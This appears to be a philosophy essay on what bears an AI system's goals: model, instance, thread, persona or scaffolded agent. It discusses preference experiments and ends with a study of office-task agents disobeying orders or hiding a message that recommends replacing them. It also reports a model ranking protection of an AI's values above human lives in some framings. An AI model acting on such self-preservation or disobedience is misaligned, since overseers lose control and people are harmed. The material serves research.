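Handfield and Bird illustrate this with a reactor containing a pile of uranium large enough to melt down and a fail-safe that will drop boron rods into it if the radiation gets too high. The uranium is disposed to melt down. In the same reactor, the system of uranium and raised rods is also disposed to melt down, although the fail-safe makes that disposition finkish, but the system that includes the fail-safe as well is not disposed to melt down. Likewise, a model could be prone to push warranties while the system of model and scaffold is not, because the scaffold deletes every mention of a warranty before the customer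 sees it.

Handfield and Bird also ask why one part of a system should determine what the whole is disposed to do, which they call the privileging problem. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't add longer numbers. They see no obvious reason to privilege its processor over the processor and memory together, although we might say that the processor can add any two numbers and the display limits it. They suggest that an evolutionary account of what each part of a brain is for might provide a reason in that case. An engineer could give a similar account of an assistant's parts, since the retailer wrote the sales prompt to give the assistant an aim and connected the payment tool to help it achieve one.

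### Losing the means and keeping the aim

Barack and Jaegle don't draw that difference between supplying an aim and supplying a means, because they are interested in whether a system succeeds. Their own example shows why it matters for goals. Wotto "wants to get back to his car" but can't navigate. He still has the aim, since he would ask a park ranger the way if he met one. So even if the ability to navigate belongs to a man and his surroundings together, the aim of getting back to the car seems to belong to the man.

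Another of their examples separates the two even more clearly. Fred is a master toolmaker of the Stone Age who has spent years perfecting his axes. George, in the year 3000, pushes buttons in an automated factory that makes tool parts even when he isn't paying attention. George in his factory makes far better tools than Fred does, but if we wanted to find someone who was trying to make a good tool, we would look for Fred.

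A better test for goals would therefore remove one part and check whether what remains still pursues the outcome by other means. If the assistant loses its payment tool and still looks for ways to close the sale, the tool was not part of what gave it that goal. If the retailer deletes the sales prompt and the assistant starts giving neutral advice, the prompt probably was. The experimenter has to leave enough in place for an attempt to be possible. The weights can't attempt anything without software to run them, so we learn nothing about their goals by removing that software.

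A notebook can supply an aim as well as a route. Suppose Notto forgets why he left the hotel, opens his notebook and reads "go to the Met". If he lost that page, the trip would end, whereas losing the directions would only slow him down. Barack and Jaegle's argument therefore applies to goals best when the aim is written down outside the agent, as it is in some AI systems.

### Agents that keep their goals in a file

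Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* discusses programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep their observations, aims and plans in text files. It compares the model to the agent's "cerebral cortex". The sentences in the files act as beliefs and desires because the scaffold gives them to the model at certain points and acts on the model's output.

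Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident begins with a written backstory that includes an occupation, relationships and goals. The scaffold adds whatever the resident observes to a file called the memory stream. The file soon becomes too long to use in full, so the model rates the importance of each memory and selects the relevant ones. It also draws general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships, and writes a plan for the day that it can revise. These conclusions and plans also go into the memory stream.

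One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Another, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him. Both residents ran on the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so if only the weights had goals, they would have had the same ones.

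Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that the host may really have wanted the party. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which wanting something means having a disposition towards actions that would tend to achieve it if one's beliefs were true. They suggest that a resident's desire consists in having a sentence of the form "You desire that..." in the memory stream, given how the scaffold uses such sentences. They doubt that a language model without such a scaffold has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

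We can test this by imagining two swaps. In the first, an experimenter pauses the town and replaces the host's sentence about the party, and any plans based on it, with Sam Moore's sentence about the election. When the town restarts, the same model reads the new text and the host starts campaigning. In the second, the experimenter leaves the files alone and replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo with a different capable model. The host probably keeps organising the party, though the invitations might be worded differently. In both cases the goal follows the text, so it seems to depend more on the file than on the weights.

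The second swap gives this result only if the new model treats the sentence as the old one did, and the flight experiment showed that models can respond to the same instruction in opposite ways. The file can't have the goal by itself either, because a printout left in a drawer would not be disposed to bring about a party. A different scaffold could even list the same sentence among events to prevent. The best candidate for what has the goal is therefore a combination of the text, a scaffold that keeps supplying it as an aim, and a model that would and could act on it. Many different models could be used in that combination, much as many batteries could power Barack and Jaegle's circuit.

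If the file states the goal, anyone who can read English can check what the agent's goal is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes language agents much safer than systems that learn their goals through trial and error. They consider whether a future model might have its own goals and plan a Valentine's Day party that secretly served those goals. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

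The first part of this reply may fit Smallville, where the scaffold prompted the model for ratings and plans, but it doesn't fit the shopping assistants. Their context windows describe the tools they can call, and a model given instructions for taking a payment has been told that its outputs have effects. The part about notes is more convincing, but it applies only to schemes that the model has to remember. A model with a habit of pushing warranties doesn't need notes, because the same weights produce the habit in every conversation. Reading an agent's files can therefore reveal goals that someone wrote down but miss one that training produced.

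Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of desire also becomes harder to apply once the model knows that it is running an agent. In *AI Wellbeing*, they deny that a marionette has desires, even if its movements are as complex as a person's, because the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does are part of the explanation of everything it does. They say the same about characters in a novel. If a model had beliefs and desires about how the host of the party should behave, the host would be like the marionette, and any desire for the party would be the model's. They could answer that GPT-3.5 Turbo had no such beliefs or desires, but this answer is harder to defend for models that better understand what they are running.

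### Otto's notebook and the coupling objection

The swaps show that the host's goal depends on a file, but not that the file is part of what has the goal. A key's power to open a door, for example, depends on a lock that isn't part of the key.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended the stronger claim for human minds in their 1998 article *The Extended Mind*, from which Barack and Jaegle adapted their three cases. The original Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga remembers where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

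Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses coupling with constitution. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature of the room changes, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. Otto's thinking may likewise depend on his notebook without taking place in it. They add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in a notebook have meaning only because of how people use them.

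The complaint about coupling is a good one against anybody who argues from dependence alone, and Barack and Jaegle come close to doing so when they appeal to agents that fail outside their usual context. Clark and Chalmers have more to go on. They list four features of the notebook that most of the things Otto depends on don't share:

1. He has it with him whenever it would be relevant.
2. He can easily get at what is in it.
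3. He accepts what he reads without checking it.
4. The information is there because he accepted it at some point in the past.

They were less sure about the fourth condition, because a person could perhaps acquire a belief through memory tampering. The conditions were meant for beliefs, but we can adapt them to aims by reading "accepts" as "acts on".

| Part of the scaffold | There whenever relevant? | Easy to read? | Does the model act on it without question? | Did the agent put it there because it accepted it? |
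|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that the model wrote and the scaffold always loads | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| The system prompt | Yes | Yes | Often, but models differ | No, the deployer wrote it |
| Notes that the scaffold finds by searching old conversations | Only if the search finds them | Yes, once loaded | Usually | Often |
| Product pages from a search tool | Only after a search | Yes | It shouldn't, since a seller may have planted instructions in them | No |
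| A filter that checks replies before the customer sees them | Yes | No, the model never sees it | No | No |

A plan that the model wrote for itself meets all four conditions, so it is the strongest candidate for being part of what has the goal. The payment tool isn't in the table because it stores no aim, although its description might store one. The filter affects what customers see and can block a sale, but it isn't part of the assistant's aim, just as a locked gallery isn't part of Otto's wish to see the exhibition.

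The system prompt is a harder case because it fails the condition Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. Suppose a nurse writes "go to the Met" in Otto's notebook while he is asleep, and he goes. We could say that she has given him an aim, or that he is doing what she wants. If he takes the entry for his own and finds another route when the street is closed, he seems to have the aim, wherever it came from. If he recognises her handwriting and goes only to please her, his aim is to please her, and he uses the entry only to learn how. The retailer's prompt raises the same question, and the answer depends on whether the model takes on the goal in the prompt or follows the prompt because it aims to do what the retailer wants.

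Adams and Aizawa's point about meaning suggests a different place for the goal. The sentences in a memory file get their meaning from English speakers, but the activations a model computes from them might have meaning of their own. The goal would then be in the running process, and the file would be one of its causes. This fits the fact that deleting the file in the middle of a conversation wouldn't stop the assistant from trying to sell, because the scaffold would already have copied the text into the context window.

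The next conversation, however, would begin without the aim. A running process can hold a goal for as long as it lasts, but organising a party takes longer than that. In Smallville, the memory stream carried the host's plan from one call of the model to the next.

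## Model, instance, thread or persona: candidates for what has the goal

Different machines may handle successive steps of the seller's assistant's work, even within one conversation. But if the assistant spends half an hour trying to sell the woman a washing machine, something must have that goal for the whole half hour. Barack and Jaegle's view that dispositions belong to agents in their contexts helps us decide which prompts and tools to count as part of that thing, but not how long it lasts or how many conversations it covers.

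*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers 2025) argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-desire" for an outcome if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that desires it, which lets him avoid claiming that these entities really want anything. Quasi-desires are easy to have and need not be mental states. A Roomba robot vacuum, for example, has a quasi-desire to get round the flat it has mapped.

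Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes this passage and objects that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, would have quasi-desires too. Congdon thinks we must eventually decide whether a language model has real desires. But if we only want to know what has the goal, it helps that even very simple systems can have quasi-desires. Every Roomba of a given type runs the same software, but each has a map of a different flat. We would say that the Roomba in Maria's flat is trying to clean her kitchen, not that the software on a million Roombas is, without having to decide whether a Roomba wants anything. It is easy to tell one Roomba from another, however, because each has a body, and the retailer's assistant doesn't.

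Beckmann and Butlin list five conditions that Chalmers thinks the thing we talk to should meet:

1. Interactivity: it really processes our messages and produces the replies.
2. Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
3. Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
4. Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that a theory ascribes to it are the ones it appears to have.
5. Unity: it is a single system.

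Persistence and coherence often conflict, because a conversation can go on after the character in it has changed completely.

### The model and the machine

Chalmers uses "model" to mean the mathematical function defined by an architecture and a set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons he gives for thinking we don't talk to it. A function is abstract and could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the assistant may learn halfway through that the woman has only £500. Even when computers run the model, it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it.

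A defender of the model can answer the objection that it is abstract by counting all the computers that run the weights as one thing. The model's lack of change isn't a serious problem for a disposition either, since a glass stays just as fragile while someone carries it from room to room. The variety of the model's behaviour is a harder objection, which the two shopping assistants illustrate.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman raise the same objection in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Their argument, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The ascriptions should be accurate, predict a good deal and be simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman doubt that any ascription to a whole model meets this standard. If we say that the model behind both assistants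 wants to sell, we will be wrong about how it treats the association's customers, and if we say that it wants to protect customers, we will be wrong about how it treats the retailer's. If we say that it wants both, we can't predict what it will tell the woman.

They think it works better to ascribe goals to instances. On their account, instances tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, as they are trained to be, and also pursue goals that the prompt specifies. The seller's assistant would therefore offer instalments but not lie about the warranty. The account would have predicted GPT-5.1's behaviour badly in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, where the instruction to serve only the customer backfired. Also, if every instance is disposed to be honest, we could just as well ascribe that disposition to the weights.

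Hardware is a worse candidate. Successive steps of a conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, so no single machine need run the whole conversation. A single processor can also handle many conversations at once. If it were computing replies for both the retailer and the association, it would have both goals.

### What connects one step to the next

The instance avoids both problems, because it covers only one conversation and can move between machines. But in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Jonathan Birch denies that a chatbot has enough continuity for anyone to be there throughout a conversation, and he calls the impression that someone is there the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step in the conversation is processed separately, and ten steps might take place in ten data centres. Only the text of the conversation and the similarity of the weights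 connect them.

Birch draws a comparison with a doctor who hands a patient's notes to a successor, since sharing the notes doesn't make the two doctors one person. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of a model don't. A second doctor who exactly duplicated the first, memories included, would presumably continue the first doctor's mental life. Keeling and Street acknowledge that this reply doesn't cover conversations that pass between different models.

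Birch also points out that many leading models contain separate sub-networks, only some of which handle a given query. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this affects only part of each layer, and that all tokens go through the same attention layers. Their main reply is that attention can carry forward a pattern of activations that plays the essential roles of an intention. Their example comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line. Attention then carried this pattern forward, and the pattern steered each word towards the rhyme.

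They also tested the stored states directly, using a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the cached activations for the model's own earlier words by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes its usual assistant character from others. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each version of the cache. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the edited ones.

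This preliminary result shows that the stored states help to cause what the model does next. Birch could reply, correctly, that any machine with the text and the weights can rebuild those states, but that may be all a goal needs. If every machine that takes over the conversation rebuilds the same plan to sell, the disposition to sell is as stable as if one machine had run the whole conversation. A single step is a poor candidate for what has the goal, because it produces only one token and can't offer instalments after a discount has failed. Birch is mainly asking whether a conscious companion is present, and a conversation might have a persistent goal without one.

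### When the model changes mid-conversation

Some services switch models during a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers doesn't think this replaces whoever we were talking to, so he identifies our conversation partner with a thread. In the definition Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before it. The instances can run different models.

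Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind. The new model can't use the old one's cached keys and values, which work only with the weights that produced them, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and form its own states. If someone switched models after "His hunger", the old model's plan to end the line with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end it with "habit".

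Whether a goal survives the switch seems to depend on whether the text reveals it. The goal of selling is in the retailer's prompt, so it will probably survive, like the party plan in Smallville. But suppose the old model planned to mention an extended warranty as soon as the woman agreed to buy. If nothing in the transcript hints at this, the new model may never mention warranties. The thread then has the goal of selling the machine, but only the first instance planned to offer the warranty.

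Congdon imagines two models taking turns writing a text one token at a time, and expects it to stay coherent, but hasn't tried it. Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. But the case could also count in favour of threads. If the two models together kept adapting their offers to the woman's objections, neither would have written a whole sentence of the sales talk, so the thread would be a better candidate for the goal than either instance.

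### Personas

The character in a conversation can also change while the model stays the same. Chalmers receives many emails from people who believe that a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long exchanges with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) that reproduced such a change. The researchers first had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' activations. In one, Gemma 2 27B, just four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. The most important direction ran from characters like teachers and librarians to characters like ghosts and demons. When a conversation gradually led a model to focus on its own experience, its activations moved away from the teachers and librarians, and it began to talk like Aura. It stopped talking this way when the researchers limited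 how far its activations could move.

A persona can also affect what a model seems to want. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strongly active for phishing.

Drawing on such results, Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts into the Aura persona contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever that model is running. Suppose a user who has been talking to Aura loses her account, starts again with the same model and coaxes it back into that character. We would naturally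 say that she has partly recovered Aura, and the model-persona view explains why.

Each view has an awkward consequence. The instance-persona view separates stretches of conversation that memory connects. After an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe, the railroad worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent but kept his memories, and we usually think of him as the same man. Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant stored earlier in the conversation. The model-persona view unites conversations that share no memories, so if two users told Aura incompatible things, one mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this much stranger than one person believing different things at different times.

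In another small experiment, they found that the persona seems to be active only while the model is writing. While the model reads the user's words, the same direction appears to represent the user instead. They suggest that the persona can still persist because the model is ready to return to it, which fits the idea of a goal as a disposition.

A more serious worry is that personas may not have clear boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that both persona views need personas to be sufficiently discrete and stable, and that researchers construct each "persona vector" by comparing activations for a trait they have selected. Finding such a vector doesn't show that there is a natural boundary anywhere along it. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three distinct personas: the assistant, the evil persona and Aura.

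Even if the boundaries are real, personas may be too broad to explain why the shopping assistants have different goals. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. A prompt to maximise sales probably gives the assistant a new task, and perhaps a role, without changing its persona. If so, the retailer's and the association's assistants have the same persona but different goals.

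### Characters, with the model as their engine

Some writers describe a language model as a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters without itself being an agent. Keeling and Street argue that these characters have minds, even though they may seem too fleeting to have them. In their view, a character emerges between a user and one or more models as each side tries to work out what the other will do. The character isn't inside any particular model, so it can survive a switch from one model to another.

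One argument that the persona, the character a model plays, can have goals relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more efficiently than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without working out every cell. Similarly, we can predict a good deal of a conversation by ascribing beliefs and desires to the character, but we could never do so by following what the processors do. On Dennett's view, this is enough for the character to have those beliefs and desires.

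Keeling and Street compare a chat with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Knowing that the bard wants to follow the queen everywhere helps predict what happens in the game. But Keeling and Street deny that the queen and the bard have minds, because positing two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, explains the game more simply than positing four.

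By the same reasoning, if the model had its own reasons for playing a salesman well, the salesman would be like the queen, or like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette, and the goal would be the model's. The account is also hard to extend to an agent that works without a user. If the retailer's assistant spends the night reordering stock, it has no user to interact with, but it could still pursue that goal.

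### Three test cases

Three variations on the shopping example separate the candidates:

- **Switch:** halfway through the conversation, the retailer's software hands it to a different model, which goes on selling.
- **Transformation:** the woman pastes in a prompt that turns the assistant into a villain, and it starts insulting her and stops trying to sell.
- **Crowd:** thousands of people use one model at once, half through the retailer and half through the association.

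We can't settle which candidate has the goal by asking the assistant what it is, because its answer might only reflect its training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with their weights, instance, model family, goal or preference.

| Candidate | Switch | Transformation | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A second bearer takes over | One bearer throughout, responding to a new prompt | One bearer with opposed goals, or with one conditional disposition |
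| Machine | The bearer changes if the hardware does | One bearer, if the hardware stays the same | Each machine may have opposed goals |
| Instance | A second bearer takes over | One bearer, whose goal changes | One bearer per conversation |
| Thread | One bearer throughout | One bearer, whose goal changes | One bearer per conversation |
| Persona within an instance | A second bearer takes over | A second bearer, if the persona changes | At least one bearer per conversation |
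| Persona across a model's instances | A second bearer takes over | A second bearer, if the persona changes | One bearer with opposed goals, if the persona is the same |
| Character | One bearer, if the character survives | Probably a second character | At least one bearer per conversation |
| Single step | A new bearer at every step | A new bearer at every step | A new bearer at every step |

If the new model keeps pursuing the goal after the switch, that favours the thread or the character as what has the goal. But if a thread passed between two models that react in opposite ways to the same instruction, as those in the flight experiment did, the thread might have no stable goal even though each instance had one. So we can't choose between threads and instances for all goals at once.

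Congdon takes the transformation to show that quasi-beliefs are of limited use, since playing a villain inverts them instantly. This seems too strong, because an object's weight also depends on its surroundings and is still useful to know. Someone who knows that the assistant is trying to sell can predict dozens of its replies, as long as nobody pastes in a prompt telling it to play a villain. How easily a prompt can change the goal is a further fact about the assistant that anyone relying on it would want to know.

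For the crowd, the simplest account assigns goals to instances or threads, because each customer's assistant has its own goal. The view that one persona spans all the conversations has more trouble. Suppose the woman wants a refund, and the association's assistant negotiates with the retailer's on her behalf. If both assistants have the same persona, then on this view a single mind is bargaining against itself. Beckmann and Butlin accept that instances of one persona could act antagonistically towards each other, and regard this as strange but not a decisive objection. But the negotiation is much easier to predict if we treat the assistants as two parties.

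### The model's one complex disposition

A defender of the model can accept all of these predictions and still say that the model has a single disposition, a function g that maps each prompt s to the goal g(s) the model pursues under it. Every instance shares this disposition, so the retailer's and the association's assistants are not evidence of incoherence. Similarly, a barrister who prosecutes on Monday and defends on Tuesday isn't confused about what she wants, because she argues for whoever has hired her.

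This defence has an advantage when training has left a habit in the weights, such as pushing warranties. Someone who thinks about the model will look for the habit wherever the model is used and consider retraining, while someone who thinks only about instances might treat each case as a separate problem.

Describing the model's disposition instead makes prediction less simple. If we know that "this assistant is trying to sell", we can predict that it will offer instalments if the woman balks at the price. To get the same prediction from the model's disposition, we need to know the prompt and what g gives for that prompt. This would be little extra work if g followed a simple rule, such as "pursue whatever goal the prompt specifies". But for GPT-5.1 the rule needs at least one surprising exception, for the instruction to serve only the customer.

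Dennett's standard gives a rough way to judge whether the conditional disposition is worth ascribing. Suppose a company has a thousand deployments of one model, and the disposition, stated as a rule, correctly gives the goal in 950 of them. The rule and fifty exceptions can then replace a list of a thousand goals, and the rule may also help predict the goal in new deployments. If the rule were right in only a hundred, it would need nine hundred exceptions and would be little shorter than the list. In the extreme case, the rule is no more informative than the list. For example, a jukebox plays a different record for each button. We could say that it has one complex taste in music, but we would still need to know which record goes with each button to predict what it will play.

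Training might make the model a better candidate. Beckmann and Butlin note that if developers managed to leave a model with only its assistant persona, there would be one mind per model on the model-persona view. But that persona could still push the £900 machine for the retailer and recommend the £400 one for the association, so the woman would still need to know whose prompt it was following.

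## Experiments that keep the weights and change the context

Whether a simple rule describes one model's behaviour under all its prompts is partly an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by running the same weights in many contexts. The simplest result would be that context makes little difference. The preferences a model showed in one conversation would then hold in every other, and it would hardly matter whether we attributed them to the model or to each instance.

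In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the preferences of large models come close to this. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders, because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes will often pick the same letter whichever outcome that letter stands for.

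### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities, numbers that measure how much a model prefers each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model chooses the fall in poverty over a new carbon tax 84% of the time, and the carbon tax over the kayak 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 84%, the outcomes in each pair are one unit apart. The fall in poverty is therefore two units above the kayak, and the model should choose it about 98% of the time. If it chose the kayak instead, its preferences would go round in a circle and no set of utilities would fit them.

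Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. To check whether the utilities guided less constrained answers too, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

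The best-known results are exchange rates. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b and calculated what quantities of two goods had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

"Utility Engineering" tested whether the utilities belonged to the model or to the form of the question by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them and relabelling the options. It also placed the questions after long logs of software repair work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. This supports treating the question as a trigger for a disposition that the weights already have, since many versions of a question set off much the same choices.

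When the prompt began "You are Joe Biden", or named another politician, Llama 3.3 70B's choices did change greatly, to fit that politician. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but for Sanders and Donald Trump the correlation was only 0.13. Mazeika and colleagues treat these as simulations of politicians, not as the model's own values. That is surely right, but the model's answers to the bare question might also be a simulation, perhaps of a helpful assistant. The other checks don't rule this out, because none of them gave the model any reason to answer differently.

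### The same question inside a writing task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tried contexts that might give a model such a reason. They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog (video diary) script, and also with no writing task, which they called the neutral framing. They named the task in a line above the question and, in a line below, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The models were Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, and together they made over 1.2 million choices.

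In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices between countries differed for each pair of framings. They found a significant difference in 111 of these 300 comparisons (37%), while chance alone would produce about 15. The count per model ranged from 15 of 60 for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

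They ran further checks on Llama 3.3 70B, to see whether any small change would have had the same effect.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The writing task, when the model had to answer without reasoning first | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| The wording of the same writing task | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is | 8 of 150 (5%) |

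All five models also shifted in the same directions, leaning further towards the Global South in vlog scripts than they did on average, and further towards the richer Global North in the neutral framing. On matters of taste, for example, Llama 3.3 70B placed Northern countries an average of 2.7 places above Southern ones in the neutral framing, but only 0.7 places above them in vlog scripts. An auditor who used only the neutral framing would therefore have overestimated how much these models favour the North in other settings.

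The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall order of preference changed little between framings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of framings. Most changes in rank were among outcomes in the same category, such as different animals or lives in different regions. World events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed rank least.

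Exchange rates moved more, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any framing was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear by chance, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates. The typical difference between two framings was a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also defined an exchange rate differently, as the ratio of two utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. If the second outcome is hardly better than no change, a tiny shift in its utility can make the ratio very large, which may explain why a few rates for Mistral Small 4 varied more than 150-fold. This problem has less effect on the median and on the price of a life in money, which varied by a factor of 1.89.

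Some of the reversals concern choices people would care about. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing vlog scripts and for none in the other three framings. A developer who tested only the neutral framing would not have seen this ranking.

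Mazeika and colleagues are therefore right that models have preferences that persist when the context changes, but these are mostly broad ones. If a model prefers saving lives to receiving money under one framing, we can expect the same preference under the other four, but how many lives in one country it would trade for a life in another depends on the context.

### The model's preference or the author's

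A ghostwriter can draft a speech against inheritance tax without objecting to the tax. Similarly, a model writing a Reddit post may choose the country it predicts a Reddit user would praise, in which case the writing task only mimics a preference. Or the model may really prefer different countries while it writes for Reddit, which would make the task a circumstance of possession.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. They reply that preferences are context-dependent either way. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict what the model will write, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out what the model's goals are, because a model that is only matching a user's expectations could express the opposite preferences to a different user.

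They chose writing tasks over personas because a writing task doesn't tell the model to be someone else. But the two are hard to separate, since by their own account a vlog script makes the model speak as the user who will deliver it. One version of the instructions asked the model to create a vlog script and "state which country you prefer", where "you" could mean the model or the user. The vlog framing also produced the ranking of North and South that differed most from the one under the neutral framing, as we might expect if the models were writing for a different speaker.

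The factual questions are further evidence that choices can change without a change in preference. Ranking Japan above Kenya for life expectancy doesn't express a preference, as ranking it higher for food would. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on democracy and life expectancy differed significantly in 14 of 20 comparisons, compared with 19 of 40 for matters of taste. The effects on factual rankings were small across the five models, and "more democratic" can be interpreted in different ways. But something other than preference must explain at least the changes on life expectancy, and it may also explain some of the changes on taste.

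The difference between the two papers' results also fits the ghostwriter explanation. In Mazeika and colleagues' test with software logs, the model answered the question after the repair work, not as part of it, whereas in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments the answer was part of the article or post. Perhaps a job affects a model's choices mainly when those choices appear in the work it produces. This is only suggestive, because the papers tested different models, and because software is a less opinionated subject than the topics discussed on Reddit.

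A more direct test would be to have the model make a decision outside the document. After writing a post praising Nigeria, for example, it could choose which of two countries receives a real donation. If the model tended to donate to whichever country it had just praised, the task would seem to have changed its preference, at least for the rest of that conversation. If it donated to the same country regardless of what it had written, the post would look more like ghostwriting. A model might stay in character while donating, so the result wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than more posts.

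As with the shopping assistants, we could also say that the weights have one standing disposition, to fit choices to the document, and that each writing task only triggers it. This description is most useful if someone can predict which documents will lead to which choices. The shift towards the South in vlog scripts is a small step towards a rule for doing so.

### Giving an assistant a reason to disobey

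A model that chooses between A and B shows a preference but does nothing to bring about the outcome it chooses. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested whether context affects what models do. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), they gave 23 models simulated office jobs in 11 environments. In one environment, a manager named Marcus tells his assistant to send an email opposing a colleague's choice of computer chips. In another, the assistant selects which messages a chief executive should read, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant.

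Each job gives the model a chance to do something Järviniemi and colleagues call unsanctioned, such as not sending Marcus's email or hiding the message from the chief executive. They varied 12 features of the context independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that chooses its actions for their consequences. These included whether the system prompt states a goal, whether the company's aims conflict with that goal, whether someone plans to replace the AI, and whether anyone will check its work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned actions. Another language model classified the resulting 628,653 samples.

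To separate the effects of the features, they fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. A rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Because the equation adds logarithms, each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed number, its odds ratio.

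An odds ratio of 1.5 has a different effect on the rate depending on where it starts:

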